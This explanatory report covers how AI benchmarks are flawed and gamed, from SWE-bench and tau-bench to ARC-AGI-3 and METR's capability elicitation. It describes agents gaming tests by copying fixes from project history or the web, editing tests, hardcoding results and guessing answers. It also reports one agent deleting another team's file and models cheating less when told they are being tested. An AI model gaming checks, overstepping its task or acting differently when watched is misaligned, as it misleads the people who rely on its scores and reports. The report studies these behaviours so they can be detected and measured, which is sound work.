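| Instructions give away part of the solution | Higher | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Higher | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

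These 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, but the share of old verdicts that were wrong may be smaller, because many of the 228 grading repairs were small changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. By this count, most of the faults lowered scores, whereas the LessWrong audit found that lenient tests were the most common problem. The count may understate how often tests were too weak, because the engineers did not write new tests and the count lists each task under only one fault.

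### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

The best agents now solve nearly all of the repaired tasks. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark evidently caused many of the failures on the old version. However, the tasks had been public for about a year, and blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the scores don't show how well these agents would do on similar tasks they had never seen.

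On a harder selection of 51 tasks, the models' scores still range from 52.9% for Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5. Each task is worth about two points, so small differences mean little, and Opus 5 has only one task left to solve.

The older benchmarks are still in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but continues to list results on 484 of its tasks. A report on a scientific AI model, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), included a SWE-bench Pro score in August, a month after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

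Newer benchmarks try to avoid both main problems by using original tasks. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects involved. According to Epoch AI, its graders check what the program does and don't require a particular way of writing it. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. This wider spread could mean that real differences between models didn't show up on older benchmarks, or that these particular tasks favored GPT-5.5 by chance.

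Other new benchmarks use much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes 34 tasks with up to 20 hours for each, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them in June. Such tasks take a lot of work to write and run, so these benchmarks are small. On SWE-Marathon, solving one more task adds five points to the score. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose by only slightly more than that in its last six months as a headline measure.

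## Agent benchmarks that give points for unsolved tasks

Most of the known faults in SWE-bench Verified made models look worse than they were. Many other agent benchmarks have the opposite fault and give points for work the agent has not done. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of fault in ten popular benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for other developers to use.

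The checklist is based on two conditions. The first, task validity, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill that the task tests. A copy of the answer left on the agent's computer breaks this condition, because the agent can solve the task by reading it. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. Weak tests that accept a faulty repair break this condition. Seven of the ten benchmarks broke the first condition and seven broke the second. Eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design.

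### An agent that does nothing

The benchmark tau-bench tests customer service agents. In its airline section, the agent deals with a simulated customer and can change bookings in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, so the grader checks that the database is the same at the end as at the start.

In 38% of the airline tasks, an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that always gives an empty reply therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

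An unchanged database is the right result for a non-refundable ticket, but an agent can produce it without looking up the ticket or knowing the airline's rules. Points earned this way also make scores hard to compare. Out of 100 tasks, one agent might pass all 38 impossible ones by doing nothing and solve 12 of the other 62, while another passes 5 impossible tasks and solves 45 of the others. Both score 50%, but the second is far better at changing bookings. Developers who follow the checklist publish the scores of simple baseline agents, which would have made this problem obvious.

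Zhu and colleagues found errors of very different sizes in other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can interfere with the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
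| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | About 28 points too low |

The figures for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could gain from the fault, and they don't show that any model gained that much. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from rechecking programs that an AI system had written. The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit, because 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken, and an agent would lose 28 points only if it could have solved all 13.

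Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had got near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks without solving a task. In the team's own paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks must be secure by design.

### Correcting CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web software. For one type of attack, the grader accepted a trace in the database's log that could appear even if the attack had failed. This inflated performance by 32.5 points. For another type, agents could reach a test server without first attacking the application. The researchers suspected a fault because agents repeatedly passed this part in trial runs. When they closed the loophole,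 success rates fell by 10%.

The paper's main result is that the checklist reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. This means 33 percentage points, so a score of 50% would become 17%.

CVE-Bench had other loopholes too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own version of the benchmark, which had 15 tasks in the results CAISI published in November 2025. On some of these tasks, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced the required effect without using the intended security flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular bug, but it overloaded the server instead. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several loopholes.

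### Why repeated training makes these faults worse

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely, whatever the agent did to earn the reward. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, five shortcuts and 19 honest attempts earn the reward, so shortcuts make up 21% of the rewarded attempts. If the next version of the agent behaves like the rewarded attempts, it will take the shortcut 21% of the time. In general,

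new odds = old odds × (shortcut pass rate / honest pass rate),

where the odds are the number of shortcuts for each honest attempt. Here they grow fivefold in every round. After three rounds, the agent takes the shortcut in 87% of its attempts and its score has risen from 24% to 89%, but its honest attempts still pass only 20% of the time.

Real training moves in smaller steps, and honest attempts usually improve too. But the formula shows that shortcuts spread fastest on tasks the agent can't yet do. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the odds of a shortcut would grow by only a quarter each round. A developer who keeps whichever version or skill file scores highest can favour shortcuts in the same way.

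Poolside, a company that makes coding models, seems to have run into this problem. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run for its model Laguna M.1. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the team suspected a shortcut. The agent had been searching each project's stored history, which still contained the later repair. Poolside removed that part of the history but did not publish a corrected score, so it is unclear how much of the 64% reflected real skill.

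The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested two related DeepSeek models on the same set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model trained with reinforcement learning to reason cheated substantially more often. This only suggests that reinforcement learning increased cheating, because the models' training also differed in other ways.

Shortcuts can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see each other's submissions. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. A system that feeds records of successful attempts back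 to its agents could therefore spread a shortcut even if their weights never change.

### Solutions found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up the answer to a public benchmark task during the test. Unlike contamination, this can happen even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended, and filtering the training data doesn't prevent it.

CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for such cases, and people checked each successful cheat it reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found a published solution three times and o3 did so once. Across 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied the fix from a newer version of the software. On five tasks, o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests but clearly would not have worked as a real fix. Without these passes, o3's score would fall by 0.4 points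 and o4-mini's by 1 point.

These are small corrections, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the tests eight times, but the edits earned no points because the grading software restores the original tests before running them. Restoring the tests keeps such edits from raising a model's score or being rewarded in any training that uses the same grader, though it doesn't stop a model from trying to cheat.

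Preventing agents from looking up answers is harder. After Poolside removed the project histories, its agent looked for the repairs on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives and other sites, sometimes without success. Many tasks need the internet, for example to download software, so blocking it completely would break them. Looking things up is also part of a programmer's job. In one Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent visited a program author's website and found the program that had inspired the task, though it was not a direct copy of the solution. Adams and colleagues do not think this is clearly cheating.

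They also added an instruction not to copy solutions from the internet or the project's history. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to cheating, this reduced copying but did not eliminate it. A clear rule at least makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it.

### What reviewers found in the logs

The largest public review of agents' logs is part of a leaderboard project led from Princeton. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, completing 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then used language models to search the logs for cheating, broken rules and technical faults. The detailed results cover 1,634 runs from three of the benchmarks.

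In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, the agent found the official answer in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The reviewers also found problems that lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway.

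The review had its clearest effect on the leaderboard's tau-bench results. The benchmark's official software includes an agent that sees a few worked examples before it starts, and some of these were actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had not noticed this from the scores alone and discovered it only after they had paid for the runs. They removed all of that agent's results.

Logs can also show harm that a score leaves out. An agent that gives up and an agent that leaks a customer's card details both get zero for the task. Some agents in the review used the wrong credit card to book a flight.

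*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. A language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting cheating in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

Cheating is much harder to find in long logs. Meta's HackBench contains 169 logs from research agents, 41 with cheating that occurred naturally and 128 with cheating that the team inserted. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a log contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. Models had to identify the exact command and were scored on F1, which combines the share of cheating commands they found with the share of their accusations that were correct. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.88 out of 100, and all but one of the other models scored below 53. A review that finds no cheating in a long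 run is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### How often the newest models cheat

According to news reports in December 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the reward hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that developers can't train on it.

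| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0%, is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to luck. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

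These percentages don't measure how much cheating inflates benchmark scores, because Gray Swan counts any behaviour that undermines the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary, even if a normal benchmark would never reward it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, they ranged from zero to 13.9% across 13 older models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

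Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But if Fable 5.2 can often recognise a test without being told, its 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios could understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

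## ARC-AGI: specialised small models, general large models and the effect of the test setup

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task has its own rule, which the system must work out from a few examples or by trial and error, so memorised answers should not help. The first version appeared in 2019, a harder one in March 2025, and a third, made of interactive games, in March 2026. Developers can still practise the format. The harness, the software that connects a model to the test, also affects scores: on the public games, a different harness raised one model's score from 13% to 95%.

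### A puzzle in words

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same format. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and its correct output. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the correct output.

Here is an invented example. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with a red shape of three cells near the top and a blue shape of five cells near the bottom. The output contains only the blue shape. In the second pair, the input has a green shape of four cells near the top and a yellow shape of seven cells near the bottom, and the output contains only the yellow shape. So far, the rule could be to keep the largest shape or to keep the lowest. In the third pair, the largest shape is at the top and the output contains only that shape, so the rule must be to keep the largest. The final input has four shapes, and the solver has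 to draw the largest with every cell in the right place.

The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, inside and outside, and counting. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark. It publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps two sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each hidden. Companies' models attempt the "semi-private" set over the internet, so those puzzles pass through the companies' computers. Competition entries attempt the private set offline.

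### Small models built for the puzzles

The foundation's yearly competition limits spending on computing to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

The 2025 winner, an Nvidia team called NVARC, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on computer-generated puzzles. During the competition, the model also trained briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering, a method called test-time training. It solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The ARChitects, whose model repeatedly revised its own answers, came second with 16.5%. MindsAI, which also used test-time training, came third with 12.6%.

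Much smaller models did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 of NVARC's total. It starts with a rough answer and numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training took over 48 hours on four H100 chips, well above the competition's limit, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

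CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts from random weights and searches for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, on the theory that a short description must have captured the rule. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The network also solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

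| System in 2025 | Parameters | Training | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle being solved | 4% | |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Puzzles only | 8% | |
| NVARC | 4 billion | Generated puzzles, then each test puzzle's examples | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | General | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not published | General | 37.6% | $2.20 |
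| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | Not published | General | 54% | $31 |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But a model with 7 million parameters did better than OpenAI's o3, one of the best general models of its time, which had scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By the end of the year, general models had overtaken the specialised ones, although Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per puzzle as NVARC.

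The smallest systems could do almost nothing except solve puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model turns grids into grids, so it can't answer a question or write a program. A CompressARC network works only on the puzzle it was trained on, so each puzzle needs a new network. Yet CompressARC worked out unfamiliar rules without practising on any other puzzle, which is what Chollet's test is meant to measure. Even a legitimate ARC score can therefore come from a system with no other skills. Opus 4.5 could also write software, but we know that from other tests.

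### Signs that general models had practised

The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained some information about ARC that was not in the prompt. ARC's files store each cell as a digit from 0 to 9, and its website displays each digit as a colour, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The test prompt contained only the digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the website's colours.

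Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had raised the score. The example is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but only weak evidence of deliberate training. The colour code is on public websites, so a model could have learned it from reading about ARC without practising any puzzles.

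Deliberate training would be easy, however. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and then train on its own successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could repeat this for millions of puzzles. Most hidden puzzles would then resemble one the model had practised, even if none matched exactly. Keeping the answers secret wouldn't help, because the model would have learned the kinds of rule that puzzle designers tend to use.

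### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to practise for. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to experiment, guess the goal and make a plan. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the agent to combine earlier discoveries in harder ways.

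Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every one.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The human figure comes from a slightly better than average player among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, and so on. The total for a game can't exceed 100%.

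When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. A model would get the same score if it finished the first of six levels at human speed in about one game in ten and completed no other levels.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. It also does not list scores on public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it published a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people made.

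### How much a harness can add

Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its record of earlier moves by writing code. The team had access to only three of the public games. On a version of another game, TR87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On the game BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize took this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen, but this harness did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games either. A better conclusion is that it solved the model's main problem in some games and not in others. Opus 4.6 also could not have scored 97.1% without being able to read the grids.

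A harness called Schema gives the model more guidance. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result, so the score partly reflects luck. They had no access to the hidden games, so it is unclear how well Schema would do on them.

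In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had been causing its model to lose information from earlier in the test. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

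OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unreliable because Sol's 13.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones, where Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness.

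Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning and compress long conversations.

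| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in the standard harness, while Faisal gives 81.2%. ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% score, but it was presumably the adapter.

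### An irrelevant obstacle or part of the skill?

The adapter gives the model its own earlier thoughts, in full or in summary, and contains no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier thoughts, so the standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage they did not have. If the test is meant to measure how quickly a model can learn an unfamiliar game, the adapter mostly removes an irrelevant obstacle.

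The adapter also made the run cheaper. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it, so a customer would have little reason to choose the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW therefore credits the harness rather than the model. But the adapter can't play a game, and everything it preserved came from the model.

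The scoring rule also makes forgetting look worse than it is. An agent that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, about what Astra scored in the standard harness. A model that has to rediscover how a game works will waste actions, so a score 37 points below 100% doesn't necessarily mean it left a third of the levels unfinished.

There is still a case for the standard harness, because deciding what to write down is part of any long job and all the models had the same opportunity to take notes. Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Argon by about 30 points with the standard harness, but the difference almost vanishes with the adapter. Some of that lead may come from better note-taking skill, and some may only show that Argon's developer trained it with software that stored information for it, so it did not need to learn to take notes.

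Schema supplies more of the skill than the adapter does, because its designers chose the strategy of turning each game into a program. Later models seem to need less of this help. ARC Prize found that Astra, without being told to, wrote the rules of new games in its own compact notation and used it to plan.

### Two readings of the rapid rise

In the official or standard harness, the top score on the semi-private games rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and about 80% in November. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% overstated the improvement because the two scores came from different setups. Without the adapter, OpenAI's best score still rose by 55 points in two months.

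One interpretation is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar things. The hidden games have new mechanics, so an agent can't win by recalling old solutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's jump in July to stronger reasoning and had seen the model write equations for reflections in one game. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds symbolic models of games, but added that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

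The other possible explanation is that companies trained their models for this kind of test. The first few games had been public since July 2025, and a developer can generate thousands of similar ones and reward a model for winning. Companies have an obvious incentive to do this, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% score near the top. ARC Prize tries to test only models that have had no special preparation, but it can't inspect their training data.

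A high score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game. General models rose from 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but some models that do well on those puzzles do very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, by Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.4%. This gap is a reason to take practice seriously, since Inkling may have practised the puzzles more, but it may instead lack the memory and planning that long games require. The two models may also have used different harnesses.

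Practising many different games could teach a model to explore and test its guesses, so the two readings can both be partly true. Giving all the models equal practice, as the Max Planck studies did, would help to distinguish between the readings, but nobody has done this for ARC-AGI-3.

### General models in the competition

By December 2026, the distinction between specialised and general systems had become less clear. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an entry around an open general model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's. The entry had to run offline on limited hardware, so Frieder removed parts of the model and stored most of the rest at very low precision. In the games, the agent keeps files of rules it has confirmed and ideas it has ruled out. Its weights don't change during a game, although some versions had extra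 reinforcement learning beforehand.

The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the leaderboards visible to contestants during the competition. Yi-Chia Chen won on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 91.3%, compared with NVARC's 24% a year earlier. Tufa Labs won on the private ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.6%. Small models had improved too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.7% on the visible ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

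These results show that high scores on hidden tasks don't require a secret commercial model or an internet connection. They are weaker evidence of general skill, since the teams designed their systems for ARC and could adjust them for months.

### What hidden tasks can and can't rule out

A model can't have memorised the answer to a task that has stayed secret. The private sets give the strongest protection, because competition entries run offline and can't send the tasks to anyone. The semi-private tasks are more exposed, so ARC Prize requires companies to promise not to keep them, but it accepts that some may leak over time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under a policy of retaining users' data, ARC Prize declined to test the model rather than hand over the tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

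ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Models can train on public tasks, so they may do better on them, and a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check stops working when scores approach 100%, since the gap has to shrink anyway. It also requires knowing which set is harder. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its paper, but as harder in its testing policy. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description better.

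Keeping the test puzzles secret does not remove chance variation in scores. ARC Prize reports a single run, and for a model with a true score of 95%, the score on 120 puzzles has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about one puzzle.

Most importantly, a high score on hidden tasks can't rule out practice on similar ones, because the hidden tasks share a format with the public tasks. A new format is a better check, at least when it is first released. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If models start near zero again in a harness that preserves their reasoning, and then improve quickly over the following months, practice will seem to explain much more of the ARC-AGI-3 results.

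## Fine-tuning a model to find the upper limit of a dangerous skill

Unlike ARC Prize, people who test models for dangerous skills sometimes train a model for the test themselves. They want to know what the model could do after someone with bad intentions had worked on it, and the released model's score can understate this. The model may refuse the task, misuse a tool or write its answer in a form the grader rejects, and a later user could easily remove any of these obstacles. Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for trying to bring out as much of a skill as possible before measuring it.

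The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall the weights, and users can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing. According to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from the European think tank CFG, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since OpenAI released the model in 2025.

### METR's procedure

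METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for elicitation in March 2024. The procedure resembles a developer's training loop, with one set of tasks for development and a separate set for the final test. The evaluator gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and puts it in the best available harness. The evaluator then runs the development tasks, reads the failures, fixes what they can and runs the tasks again. They stop when no easy fixes remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important.

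METR also wanted to make it harder for developers to cheat. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a safety test while keeping most of the skill. Training the model before the test may undo the adjustment.

METR mainly distinguishes between spurious and real failures. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a bug fix, a better harness or a little training would remove it on nearly any task, while a real failure has no obvious fix.

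METR's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o include an example of a spurious failure. The agent had to find a secret word from its hash, a string of characters computed from the word. It wrote a program to try combinations of letters, made one attempt and then submitted a random guess, "fence". METR's guidelines count giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, because a reminder about the remaining budget could help on any task.

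Another task from the same tests, which takes a person about eight hours, requires the agent to break a cipher and recover its key. If the agent misunderstands how the cipher scrambles its input and builds its whole attack on that mistake, it has really failed. Telling it to keep trying won't help, and an explanation of this cipher would be useless on most other tasks.

Some failures fall between the two, and METR calls these tradeoffs. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

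When a failure on a test task is spurious, the evaluator may fix its cause and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The final score is meant to estimate what the model could do after more work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work.

METR sorted 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs and classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. The team went back to the mistake, had the model retry until it produced an action without that fault, and let it continue. The agent succeeded in four of the ten. The guidelines allow counting spurious failures as successes, but counting all ten would have overstated what this repair could achieve. Even the four successes are hard to interpret, because METR does not report how often an ordinary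 second attempt would have worked. However, half of the runs that still failed got stuck repeating an action, which METR also lists as a spurious fault.

The guidelines also cover overestimates. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting. METR recommends choosing the best of several versions, but the chosen version's score will then owe something to luck. If an agent seems to have memorised a task, evaluators need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations, before they exclude that task. Without this rule, a developer could dismiss any worrying score as memorisation.

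METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

### How much was left to gain from GPT-4?

In a companion experiment, METR measured how much elicitation could improve the performance of a model its developer had already trained well. The experiment used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with the help of the web.

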